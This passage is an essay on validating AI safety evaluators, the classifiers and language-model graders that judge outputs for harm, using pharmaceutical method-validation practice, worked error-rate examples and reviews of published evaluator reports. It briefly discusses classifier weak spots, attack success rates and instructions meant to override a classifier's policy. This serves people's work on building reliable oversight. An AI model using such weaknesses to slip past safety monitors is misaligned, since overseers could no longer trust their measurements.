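# What a formal validation protocol for AI safety evaluators should require

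## What is method validation, and what counts as an AI safety evaluator?

Method validation is a planned study showing that a measuring procedure is fit for a stated purpose. For example, a laboratory that tests tablets for a drug company has to show that its procedure measures the active ingredient accurately and does not mistake something else in the tablet for it. A written protocol sets the pass marks, or acceptance criteria, before the study begins. Laboratories that test food or blood also have to check their methods before anyone relies on the results.

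AI developers have their own measuring procedures. They must judge thousands of outputs to learn how often a language model gives harmful answers, and RAND, a US research institute, names the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the main constraint. Developers therefore leave much of this judging to evaluators. An evaluator is an automatic classifier or language-model grader that labels or scores an AI system's output for safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government AI institutes, describes automated evaluations as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI models, and notes that the grader is often a language model too.

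The rules for checking such graders are much less settled than the rules for checking a drug test. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argued that the field should learn from industries with a longer history of safety testing, including pharmaceuticals. That paper was about whole evaluations, whereas a grader is one instrument inside an evaluation. The closest laboratory practice for an instrument is method validation.

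### Two kinds of evaluator

A trained classifier is a model fitted to examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each output it evaluates a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict, so that an output scoring above 0.5, for example, counts as harmful. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless outputs but misses more harmful ones, so the same model with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 makes two different evaluators.

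A prompted grader is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions along with the text to judge. The instructions might define harm, give a few examples and ask for a yes or no, or for a score from 1 to 5. Prompted graders require no training, so they are quick to build and to alter. Editing one sentence of the instructions, changing a sampling setting or updating the underlying model can change the verdicts. Validation should therefore cover the model, prompt, settings and threshold together, much as a chemist validates a full written procedure and not just the instrument.

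### Right and wrong verdicts: a worked example

Take an invented batch of 1,000 chatbot outputs. According to the reference labels (the verdicts treated as correct, usually from trained people), 100 of them are harmful. The evaluator flags 90 of these, and it also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Statisticians lay out such results in a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
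|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Several figures follow from it:

- The true positive rate is the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator flags: 90 / 100 = 90%. The 10 that it misses are false negatives.
- The true negative rate is the share of harmless outputs that it passes: 855 / 900 = 95%. The other 45 are false positives, which makes the false positive rate 5%.
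- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (90 + 855) / 1,000 = 94.5%.
- The share of flags that are right is 90 / 135, or 67%. In medicine this is the positive predictive value.

Accuracy is the least informative of these. An evaluator that passed everything would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 outputs are harmless. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* (Bustin, 2024) gives an example from virus testing in which a test found 9 infections, missed 20 and correctly cleared 300 uninfected people. The test's accuracy is 94%, almost the same as the invented evaluator's, but its true positive rate is only 31%.

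In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges and report that people usually validate such judges by exact-match agreement, with no correction for chance. When the comparison is with reference labels, exact-match agreement is the same as accuracy. An evaluator that flagged 135 of the 1,000 outputs at random would still agree with the labels about 79% of the time.

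The true positive rate measures the evaluator on harmful outputs, and the true negative rate measures it on harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct, 67% here, also depends on the base rate, which is the true share of harmful outputs in the population (10% in this case). If harmful outputs were rarer, the 67% would fall, even with the same evaluator.

### What each use makes costly

People put evaluators to at least four uses, and the same errors do different damage in each.

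- Scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts on which developers compare models.
  - The evaluator flags 135 outputs in 1,000, so it reports a harm rate of 13.5% where the truth is 10%. If every model suffers the same distortion, the ranking survives.
  - The costly errors are the uneven ones. Suppose a second model is worse, with a true harm rate of 12%, but writes in a style that lowers the evaluator's true positive rate to 70%. Its reported rate is 0.70 × 12% + 0.05 × 88% = 12.8%, and it now looks safer than the first.
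- Scoring attacks. Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which, by the evaluator's verdict, the attack drew out a harmful answer.
  - False positives inflate this figure. With a false positive rate of 5%, an attack that never works still scores 5%.
  - Someone who tests a defence has more to fear from false negatives, since they make a leaky defence look sound.
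- Filtering live traffic. A company may run the evaluator on real conversations and block whatever it flags. Each false positive is then a customer who asked for something harmless and got nothing. Harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones in most products, so even a small false positive rate can mean a lot of these customers. False negatives let harmful text through to users.
- Informing a release decision. Here false negatives are probably the worse error. Staff can look again at 135 flagged outputs and throw out the 45 mistakes. Nobody is likely to look again at the 865 that passed, and 10 of those are harmful.

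Whether a true positive rate of 90% is good enough therefore has no answer until someone says what the evaluator is for.

### How a validation study works

Medicines laboratories have to settle that question first. Their main international guideline is ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), known as Q2(R2). ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, brings drug regulators and the industry together to agree on common technical guidelines. It has had a text on this subject since the 1990s and adopted the current one in November 2023. The guideline took effect in the EU in June 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*. Q2(R2) covers the tests used to release a batch of medicine for sale and to track how the medicine keeps in storage.

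A study under Q2(R2) runs roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory states the intended purpose of the procedure.
2. It writes a protocol before the study. The protocol names the purpose, the performance characteristics to test (properties such as accuracy or precision) and the criteria for each.
3. It runs the tests, using materials whose identity, purity or other relevant properties it has documented.
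4. It sums up the results in a validation report.

The planning template in the *Guides* from Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, also has fields for the materials, the number of repeats, the order of the experiments, the statistics, and how the laboratory will decide whether the method is fit for purpose.

A laboratory that sets its criteria after seeing the results can declare almost any result good enough. Suppose the protocol for the invented evaluator requires a true positive rate of at least 85%. The observed rate of 90% is above that threshold, but ICH also expects the confidence interval around an accuracy result to be compatible with the criterion, unless the laboratory can justify an exception. With only 100 harmful outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. On a strict reading, the evaluator has not passed yet, and the team needs more harmful examples.

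Q2(R2) does not recommend acceptance criteria, or pass marks, and experts from the US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, complain about this in European Pharmaceutical Review. Some of that seems unavoidable, since the right number depends on the use. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) defines fitness for purpose using criteria agreed between the analyst and the end user of the data. For a safety evaluator, the end user is whoever acts on the verdicts, such as the people who decide on a release, and they may not be involved when an engineer writes the grading prompt.

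Stating the purpose is also harder for AI than for tablets. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers often design generative systems to be open-ended, which makes it difficult to define precisely what an evaluation should measure. A chemist can write "less than 0.1% of impurity X" in one line, but defining "not harmful" takes a policy document, and people will still disagree about particular cases.

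One part of the guideline fits machine learning well. It covers procedures that use a fitted model to turn many inputs into one result, such as inferring a tablet's drug content from a whole spectrum of light. Under ICH, the laboratory first fits and tunes the model, then validates it on independent samples. These samples serve as a held-out test set does in machine learning, and they have the same weakness. ICH's glossary allows them to come from the same batch as the samples used for fitting, so a pass does not necessarily show how the model would perform on a new batch.

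### Validating, verifying and transferring

Validation shows that a method can do the job. Laboratories do not repeat a full validation every time they adopt a method. Verification, as the Standards Council of Canada defines it, shows that a particular laboratory can properly perform a validated method. ISO (2021), in its standards for food microbiology, similarly defines verification as showing that a validated method performs "in the user's hands". Transfer means moving a validated procedure to another laboratory, for which ICH asks for some revalidation, a comparison on representative samples, or both.

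Under the US rules for clinical laboratories, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the difference determines what a laboratory must demonstrate. A laboratory that introduces an unmodified test cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must show that it gets accuracy, precision and a range of reportable results comparable to the manufacturer's. A laboratory that modifies the test, or builds its own, must establish those figures itself. Where they apply, it must also establish the smallest amount the test can detect and which other substances interfere with it.

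By analogy, a team that adopts a validated evaluator unchanged needs only to verify it. A team that rewrites the grading prompt in a way that could shift verdicts, or applies the evaluator to a new kind of content, needs to validate it. Under the Canadian guidance, a method from the scientific literature also needs validation, whether or not the publication gives performance data. An evaluator copied from a research paper would therefore need validation even if the paper reports high accuracy.

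### Which tests does a safety evaluator need?

ICH does not expect every procedure to undergo every test. It matches tests to the question that the procedure answers, as follows (the example questions are added):

| | Identity test | Limit test | Quantitative impurity test | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example question | Is this the right drug? | Is the impurity below the limit? | How much impurity is there? | How much of the drug is there? |
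| Specificity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration across the range | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower limit | No | Detection limit | Quantitation limit | No |
| Accuracy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Specificity here means that the method responds to its target and to nothing else in the sample. The detection limit is the smallest amount the method reliably detects, and the quantitation limit is the smallest amount it can measure acceptably well. Precision is how closely repeated results agree. "No" means laboratories do not normally run the test for that purpose.

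A yes/no safety verdict is more like a limit test than an identity test, because the amount of harm in an output varies. One usable instruction may sit inside pages of harmless text, and a content policy has to set a threshold somewhere between a vague remark and a working recipe. Like a limit test, the verdict therefore needs specificity and a detection limit.

A protocol for evaluators should add accuracy and precision to the limit-test column, which omits both. Chemists can presumably leave them out because a good limit test gives the same correct answer nearly every time on a sample well away from the limit. Evaluators are less reliable than that. The invented one misclassifies 5% of harmless outputs, and a prompted grader can return different verdicts on the same text.

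ICH's provisions for fitted models allow a laboratory to describe the accuracy of a classification by its misclassification rate, which is 5.5% for the invented evaluator. But the misclassification rate is just one minus accuracy, so it has the same limitation. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) seems a better model for yes/no verdicts. It covers medical tests with a positive or negative result, and its recommended measures include the true positive and true negative rates together, with confidence intervals. The FDA reserves those names for comparisons with the best available method of determining who has the condition, and whether human labels meet that standard is a separate question.

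A graded score, such as 1 to 5 for severity, is closer to a quantitative test, so range, accuracy and precision all apply, though imperfectly. The scores give little more than an order, and a 4 need not mean twice as much harm as a 2. A chemist can prepare a sample with twice as much impurity and check that the reading doubles, but nobody knows how to prepare a text with twice as much harm. The FDA guidance leaves ordered results out of its scope. If a team then applies a threshold to the score, it has a limit test again.

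Benchmark scores and attack success rates complicate this, because the published figure is a quantity even when each verdict behind it is a yes or no. ICH calls the final calculated value the "reportable result," and when that value is a harm rate, the quantitative tests ought to apply to it. The invented evaluator would then have an obvious accuracy problem, because it reports a harm rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%.

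### Two meanings of specificity, and two of robustness

In medical statistics, including the FDA guidance, "specificity" means the true negative rate. ICH uses the word for the extent to which other substances in the sample disturb the result. Bustin calls the first diagnostic specificity and the second analytical specificity. For a virus test, analytical specificity means that the test should detect the different variants of the virus and should not react to the virus's close relatives.

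An evaluator can have good specificity in one sense and poor specificity in the other. Suppose that all 45 false positives in the example are answers to medical questions that mention drug doses, and that the batch contains no other answers of this kind. The true negative rate is still 95%, but the evaluator wrongly flags every harmless answer that mentions a dose. A chemist would say that doses interfere with the measurement. If the same evaluator were used on a medical chatbot, the 95% would not indicate how well it would perform. It is safest to use "specificity" only in the laboratory sense and "true negative rate" for the other.

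"Robustness" is similarly ambiguous. ICH uses it to mean that results hold when the laboratory deliberately varies the method's own settings, such as temperature or flow rate. The equivalent test for a prompted grader is to reword its instructions. Changes in the material under test, such as a harmful answer written in a polite tone or an unusual format, belong under specificity. Writers on AI tend to use "robustness" for both, so when RAND lists "low robustness" among the faults of existing language-model judges, the phrase could mean either.

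A team can deal with sensitivity to prompt wording by trying several wordings and locking one. This fits ICH's placement of robustness testing in the development phase, normally before the validation study starts. But the team can't fix in advance what outputs a model will produce, so it has to test for interference in the validation study itself.

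## How are safety evaluators validated today?

Developers check their evaluators and publish the results. Much of what they publish compares an evaluator with others on shared test sets. These comparisons help people choose between evaluators, but they don't show that any of them is good enough for a particular job.

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of attacks on language models, is an early example. Its developers checked its classifier on about 600 human-labelled samples. If half of the samples were harmful and the classifier caught 90% of those, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from about 86% to 93%, which is narrow enough for many purposes.

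### What developers publish

Practice varies a lot, even across five more recent documents:

- OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a written policy and label content under it.
- *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) includes GuardSet, a labelled dataset for safety evaluators.
- *GLiGuard* (2026) and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) each introduce a classifier and analyse its errors.
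- *Exstill* (2026) is mainly about a computer chip, but its developers also compare their own safety classifier with several rivals.

The table sets what they published against the items that a laboratory would settle in a protocol.

| Protocol item | What developers published |
|---|---|
| Number of reference labels | About 600 for HarmBench; 128 in the human check of GuardSet; no number from OpenAI |
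| Who labelled | For the GuardSet check, a PhD student and an undergraduate in computer science; no information from OpenAI |
| Error rates by direction | *HaloGuard 1.0*: 9.5% of harmful items missed, 4.3% of harmless items flagged. *Exstill*: 9.8% of harmless but alarming prompts flagged. OpenAI: none |
| Tests under changed conditions | *Exstill*: translated test sets. OpenAI: 14 languages and known attacks, but with the models acting as chatbots |
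| Pass marks set in advance | None from OpenAI |

The GuardSet check tested the dataset's labels, not an evaluator. One reviewer agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. This is a good result, but the sample is so small that even with no errors in it, the true share of wrong labels could be nearly 3%. That much label error would matter a great deal when testing an evaluator that misses 3% of all harm, though hardly at all for one that misses a third.

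Wrong labels can account for much of a good evaluator's measured error rate. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that correcting labels in its English benchmark cut the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, because the paper judged most of the content the model had apparently missed to be harmless. The model's false positive rate fell only from 4.3% to 3.2%, and the paper still counts 97% of the false positives as genuine mistakes. *GLiGuard*, by contrast, considers the labels debatable in "a notable portion" of its classifier's false positives, and concludes that the true false positive rate is lower than the benchmark scores indicate.

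Both teams may be right about their own classifiers, but both sets of developers judged the disputed labels after seeing the evaluator's verdicts. Reviewing only an evaluator's apparent errors can only improve its figures, because cases where the evaluator agreed with a wrong label are never checked. A protocol could avoid this problem by naming in advance who settles disputes and having that person also review a sample of the cases where the evaluator and label agree.

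### Why one headline score is not enough

For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI reports accuracy and F1, a common summary score in machine learning. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false positives + false negatives)

The invented evaluator from the worked example has 90 correct flags, 45 false positives and 10 false negatives, so its F1 is 180 / 235, or 77%. A second evaluator that catches only 70 of the 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 13 harmless ones also has an F1 of 77% (140 / 183), though it misses three times as many harmful outputs. The second evaluator is much worse for a release decision, but a company filtering customers' conversations might prefer it.

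Both gpt-oss-safeguard models have an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. Based on that score alone, each model's true positive rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 100%.

*Exstill* shows that classifiers that detect harm about equally well can differ in how often they flag harmless prompts. Its developers' 4-billion-parameter classifier and a rival of the same size, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, score within a point of each other at detecting harm. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the developers' classifier flagged 9.8% of prompts, and the rival flagged more than twice as many. Across gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models, the rate ranged from 17.8% to 29.2%. These numbers come from a competitor, so they should be treated with some caution. But OpenAI's report gives no false positive rate for gpt-oss-safeguard, so prospective users have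 to look for one elsewhere.

OpenAI's internal test is hard to interpret for a different reason. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels on every policy, but it doesn't say how many policies there were. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% right, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and 52.2% for an evaluator that OpenAI uses internally. If errors on different policies were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 68% accuracy per policy with two policies and about 93% with ten.

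The comparison supports OpenAI's claim that a small model can match or beat a much larger one at this task. It doesn't show whether 46.3% is good enough, because nobody set a pass mark for a stated use. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than its models, and may be preferable for more complex risks.

### Changed conditions, and graders nobody graded

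OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models in 14 languages and under attack, but only as chatbots. The language results come from a general-knowledge exam, which OpenAI's report notes does not directly assess how well the models classify content. The attack tests measure whether the models can be tricked into giving harmful answers. Users who want to know whether gpt-oss-safeguard misses harmful text in Swahili, or text written to get past it, have to test that separately.

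*Exstill* tested classification in other languages, using translated versions of existing benchmarks and a set of toxic prompts that native speakers had adapted. This comes closer to what a protocol needs. A translated English insult may not be one that Portuguese speakers would use, but the prompts adapted by native speakers presumably reduce this problem.

To measure how safely the models behave as chatbots, OpenAI's report also relies on its own language-model graders, which decided whether each output broke OpenAI's policies. On the older of the two test sets, the gpt-oss-safeguard models generally scored within 1 to 3 points of the models they were built from. The report gives scores to three decimal places but no error rates for the graders. A difference of a point or two means little unless the graders err about equally often on both models, and the report gives no evidence on whether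 they do.

This seems to be common in the wider literature. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). In 79% of them, the main or only measure is a yes/no proportion, such as the share of attacks that succeed, usually reported without a confidence interval. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for where the levels are set. In some of the other 22, a language model assigned the levels.

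Developers' reports on new models, often called system cards, have related gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) says that these reports frequently leave out basic details of method. One of its examples is OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which OpenAI turned a published biology benchmark's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. OpenAI's reason, that this made the test harder and more realistic, is sensible. But an answer key is enough to mark a multiple-choice test, whereas a person or a model has to judge open-ended answers. A change like this therefore adds a new part to the measurement, which outsiders can't assess unless the developer describes it.

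### Evaluators that the user finishes

Older classifiers came with fixed categories of harm, so a developer's validation could in principle cover everything a user would do with them. This is less true of newer ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) points out that people can read a plain "safe" or "unsafe" label differently under different safety policies. One response is to let the user supply the policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (August 2026) do. Shieldstral takes a policy in ordinary language and returns a single continuous score, and users can switch to a new policy without retraining the classifier.

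A user who writes the policy and picks the threshold has built an evaluator that the developer never tested. OpenAI obtained its F1 scores with its own policies on one dataset and a short handwritten prompt on another. Those scores don't show how well the model would apply, say, a hospital's policy on self-harm. The people who deploy these newer evaluators can start from the developer's report, but they therefore have to do much of the validation themselves, as a clinical laboratory does when it modifies a test.

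### What published guidance asks for

Four sets of guidance since mid-2025 bear on this, and none of them is mainly about evaluators of harm.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most advanced models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. NIST released its draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. On July 23, UK AISI announced the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

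| Guidance | Tests it covers | What it asks that bears on the grader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Evaluations of models with systemic risk | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for those who sign |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | Disclosure of the grading model, the process and any comparison with other graders | Voluntary |
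| NIST draft | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capabilities | Debugging, statistical uncertainty and qualified claims for the whole evaluation | Voluntary |
| International Network | Automated evaluations, largely of capabilities | Validation against human judgements | Advisory |

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) covers the quality of reporting and explicitly does not address the quality of the tests themselves. If people did the grading, its checklist calls for the level of agreement between them. If a model did it, the summary checklist calls only for a statement of whether anyone compared the model with human or other automatic graders. On a literal reading, a developer could meet that item by writing "we made no comparison". That would still be better than saying nothing, because readers would know how much weight to give the result.

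STREAM includes something like a pass mark. It calls for developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would disprove their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. But these criteria apply to the model under test, and a grader's errors can produce the wrong verdict. Suppose a developer declares in advance that a score below 50% on a chemistry benchmark rules out concern, and the model's true score is 52%. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones would report a score of 49.2% (0.90 × 52% + 0.05 × 48%), so the model would pass because of the grader's errors.

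The International Network recommends that automated scoring be "validated against human judgements on a representative sample", and gives the same advice for language-model judges and for tools that scan transcripts for cheating. It also recommends checking graders for bias and logging their verdicts. Teams may want to use several judges and measure how often they agree.

One of its optional suggestions is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects a large set of automatic verdicts using a small set of human ones. In its simplest form, a team has people label a random sample of outputs, measures how far the evaluator overstates or understates the harm rate on that sample, and adjusts the overall rate by that amount. The invented evaluator reports a harm rate of 13.5%. If it overstated the rate by 3.5 points on the human-labelled sample, the corrected figure would be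 10%. Errors in the human labels carry over into the correction, and with a small sample it will be noisy.

The document doesn't set a sample size or a pass mark for the grader. If 10% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 harmful ones. If the evaluator catches 18 of those 20, the 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from about 70% to 97%. A team could therefore follow all of the Network's advice and still not know whether its evaluator misses 3% or 30% of harmful outputs. The Network recommends power analysis, a calculation of how much data a study needs, for choosing the number of test items but not for the human check of the grader. The document's glossary also calls preregistration best practice, meaning that researchers agree on their approach and objectives before they collect data. This is similar to a laboratory protocol, and a team could apply it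 to a grader.

**Scope.** The Network leaves several kinds of test out of its document:

- attacks on a model's safeguards, including automated tests of whether it refuses harmful requests
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which it calls propensity evaluations
- tests of AI agents, although it says many of the same practices apply to them

Attack success rates belong to the first group, and how often a chatbot gives harmful answers seems to belong to the second. So the clearest official advice on validating a grader formally covers graders that mark exam-style answers, but leaves out most of what harmfulness evaluators do. Teams can still apply the advice to that work, and the Network says future publications may cover these areas.

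Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the NIST draft as similarly focusing on capabilities, although many of the draft's practices also apply to other properties of models. The Princeton researchers review the draft practice by practice, and their account mentions no pass mark for graders. They do show why grading errors matter. They tested whether customer-service agents could tell when they were likely to fail. Some of the benchmark's own grading was wrong, so an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks they had verified, scores on this measure improved for almost every agent. They asked NIST to warn people about such errors. They also suggested that reliability thresholds could inform AI deployment decisions, as they do in aviation, where aircraft systems have to meet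 set reliability targets before they enter service.

It is unclear whether the draft has been finalized. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates from its AI centre included no final version, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the list doesn't seem to include the draft either.

Of the four, only the EU Code has much legal force. The International Network notes that the Code's Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In ordinary research usage, a result is internally valid if it is sound within the test and does not come from a flaw in the method. External validity, as the Network puts it, concerns whether results from test conditions generalise to the real world. Reproducibility usually means that someone who repeats the work gets a consistent result.

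A poor grader can undermine all of these, so the requirement arguably applies to evaluators even though it concerns whole evaluations. A provider could hardly claim internal validity for a harm rate if its grader missed a third of the harm. The Code sets no maximum miss rate, so it is unclear whether missing a twentieth would be acceptable. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains no performance indicators, and the chairs who drafted it told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. Leaving them out was probably wise because the Code covers so many kinds of risk. ICH doesn't set numerical limits either, but it expects laboratories to set their own before the study.

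Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The European Commission (2025) says these providers can rely on the safety and security chapter to meet their obligations under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the resulting presumption of conformity a strong incentive to sign, since regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. These duties fall on model providers, so a firm that only makes a safety classifier would be affected indirectly, if a provider asked it for evidence that the classifier works.

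## What should an evaluator's verdicts be checked against?

A maximum miss rate means little unless someone knows which outputs were really harmful. Chemists can often establish the correct answer for their tests. They run the method on a reference material of known purity and compare the result with that purity. Under ICH's guideline, they can also add a known amount of the substance to a sample that contains everything else, or measure the same samples with a second method that ideally works on a different principle. They should report the second method's accuracy.

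Safety teams mostly rely on a second method too, and that method is people. They seldom report how accurate the people are.

### The reference should be at least as good as the evaluator

When a procedure uses a fitted model, ICH requires a correct value or category for each independent validation sample. The correct answer typically comes from a reference procedure that is already validated or appears in a pharmacopoeia (an official book of drug standards). The reference procedure should perform at least as well as the laboratory expects the new one to.

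The worked example shows why this matters. Suppose people label the 1,000 outputs and make errors at the same rates as the invented evaluator, catching 90% of harm and wrongly labelling 5% of harmless outputs. They would call 135 outputs harmful, and only 90 of those would be. Now check three evaluators against their labels:

- A flawless evaluator flags the 90 and passes the other 45, so its measured true positive rate is 90 / 135 = 67%. It would fail a pass mark of 85%.
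- An evaluator with the same error rates as the people, but making its mistakes independently, would score about 62%.
- An evaluator that copied every human mistake would score 100%.

The third case could easily happen if the same people label both the training data and the test set. Sampling the two sets independently doesn't prevent it, because the labellers bring the same misunderstandings to both.

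There is good reason to doubt that a single person's labels meet ICH's rule when the evaluator is a strong grader. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) notes that on standard benchmarks, powerful language models often agree with human labels at least as well as human labellers agree with each other. If so, it is hard to argue that one person's label is more reliable than the grader's verdict. The relabelling of HaloGuard's benchmark adds to the doubt, since it removed about two-thirds of the smaller model's apparent misses, although HaloGuard's own developers did the relabelling.

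Using several labellers reduces errors from occasional slips. If three people each get 90% of verdicts right and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. But if all three misread the same clause of the policy, or none of them knows enough chemistry to tell whether a recipe works, the majority will be wrong too. Those cases need a better method, such as asking a specialist or running supposed malware on an isolated machine. A team that can't do this for every item could do it for a random sample and use the results to estimate how often its ordinary labellers are wrong.

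ICH also says that, whenever possible, the laboratory should run both procedures on the same samples within a reasonable period, in case the samples or measurements change. For an evaluator, this would mean labellers get exactly the same text as the evaluator, including any earlier conversation, and work from the same version of the policy.

The ICH glossary defines accuracy as closeness to a "conventional true value" or an "accepted reference value", not to absolute truth. An accepted value is probably the most anyone can hope for when judging harm, and the protocol should specify who decides what to accept.

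### The definition of harm is part of the method

Changing the definition of harm in effect creates a new evaluation method, even if the evaluator is otherwise the same. Similarly, a chemist who switches from measuring all the lead in a soil sample to measuring only the lead a body could absorb has a new method, even with the same instrument.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which people can observe directly, from a construct, which is abstract and can only be measured through a chosen stand-in. "Harmful" is a construct. A labelling rule turns it into something closer to a criterion. Checking an evaluator's verdicts against the labels then supports claims about how well the verdicts follow that rule, but good agreement doesn't show that the rule captures harm.

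Two common kinds of rule can disagree about the same text. One scores willingness: an answer is harmful if the model complied with a harmful request. The labels in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of refusals, work this way. The other scores the content, and for weapons or hacking the natural version asks whether the content would actually work. The answers below are invented:

| Answer to a request for a dangerous recipe | Scored on willingness | Scored on whether it would work |
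|---|---|---|
| A correct recipe | Harmful | Harmful |
| A confident recipe that can't work | Harmful | Harmless |
| A refusal that gives away the crucial step while explaining the danger | Harmless | Harmful |
| A plain refusal | Harmless | Harmless |

Suppose that labellers in the worked example scored willingness, and that 30 of the 100 harmful outputs contain recipes that can't work. The evaluator flagged 27 of those 30. If the team relabels for whether the content works, and nothing else changes, the evaluator's true positive rate is still 90% (63 of 70). But its false positive rate rises from 5% to 7.7% (72 of 930), and fewer than half of its flags are correct. It flags 13.5% of outputs as harmful, when the true rate is 7%.

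Which rule is better depends on the question. Willingness is the better thing to measure if the question is whether refusal training worked, since a model that gives a useless recipe when asked might give a useful one once it is better at chemistry. The content of the response matters more for deciding whether a model would help someone build a weapon today. A team shouldn't validate an evaluator against one kind of label and then use it to answer the other question.

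### Will the evaluator use the definition it is given?

An evaluator may not follow the right definition even if the labellers do. Alloula and colleagues tested this on 13 models, ten general-purpose and three built for safety classification. Their main datasets were 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and 194 English prompts that mention events or slang from after July 2024. They added 1,000 items from SORRY-Bench.

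For the first two datasets, professional annotators recorded which category of harm each text touched on and how severe it was. The researchers then applied a written policy to these labels to get the verdicts. When they changed the policy, they could calculate the new correct verdicts without relabeling the texts.

They gave each judge several versions of the instructions:

- no safety definition at all
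- an ordinary definition, similar to those of the large AI companies
- a definition that made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe
- a stricter definition, under which even neutral information about a harmful topic was unsafe
- an absurd definition, under which only ball sports were unsafe

The judges' accuracy with no definition was within 2 percentage points of their accuracy with the ordinary definition. A high score on a standard benchmark therefore doesn't show that a prompted grader used the policy.

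On the multilingual prompts, the two altered definitions should have changed over 15% of verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, so they made at most about a third of the changes they should have. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

The judges seem to have misapplied the altered policies mainly because safety training gives them a fixed idea of what "unsafe" means, rather than because they couldn't understand the policies. When the researchers kept the definitions but removed all mention of safety, so that judges sorted texts into "1" and "2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, though still less than they should have. Most of them also handled the ball-sports policy correctly.

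There were exceptions even on ball sports. When the texts were truly harmful but had nothing to do with sport, the Claude models and a small Cohere model got 15% to 45% of them wrong. Two of the safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Nemotron, also did poorly. This may be partly deliberate. A company might well want its safety classifier to resist an instruction to treat self-harm as fine, since an attacker could write the same instruction. But that classifier wouldn't suit users with a legitimate reason to change the policy, such as a newsroom that needs to write about violence.

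These results are limited because the study tried only two realistic changes to the definition, and its judges date from 2024 to early 2026, so newer models may adapt better. Alloula and colleagues also cite earlier work on four judges, some of which did adapt when a strict policy became lenient. The test takes little work to copy once the labels record category and severity. A protocol could require teams to change the policy in a way that alters a known set of verdicts, and to measure how many of those verdicts the evaluator changes. Accuracy under the original policy cannot replace this measurement, because the study found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and how readily it adapts.

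Some disagreements arise simply because the labeller knew something the evaluator didn't. When the researchers added a short explanation of the unfamiliar terms in the English prompts, the judges' F1 score rose by 0.06 on average. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual prompts, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Adding explanations to disputed items is worth trying before concluding that either the evaluator or the label is wrong.

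### When more than one answer is acceptable

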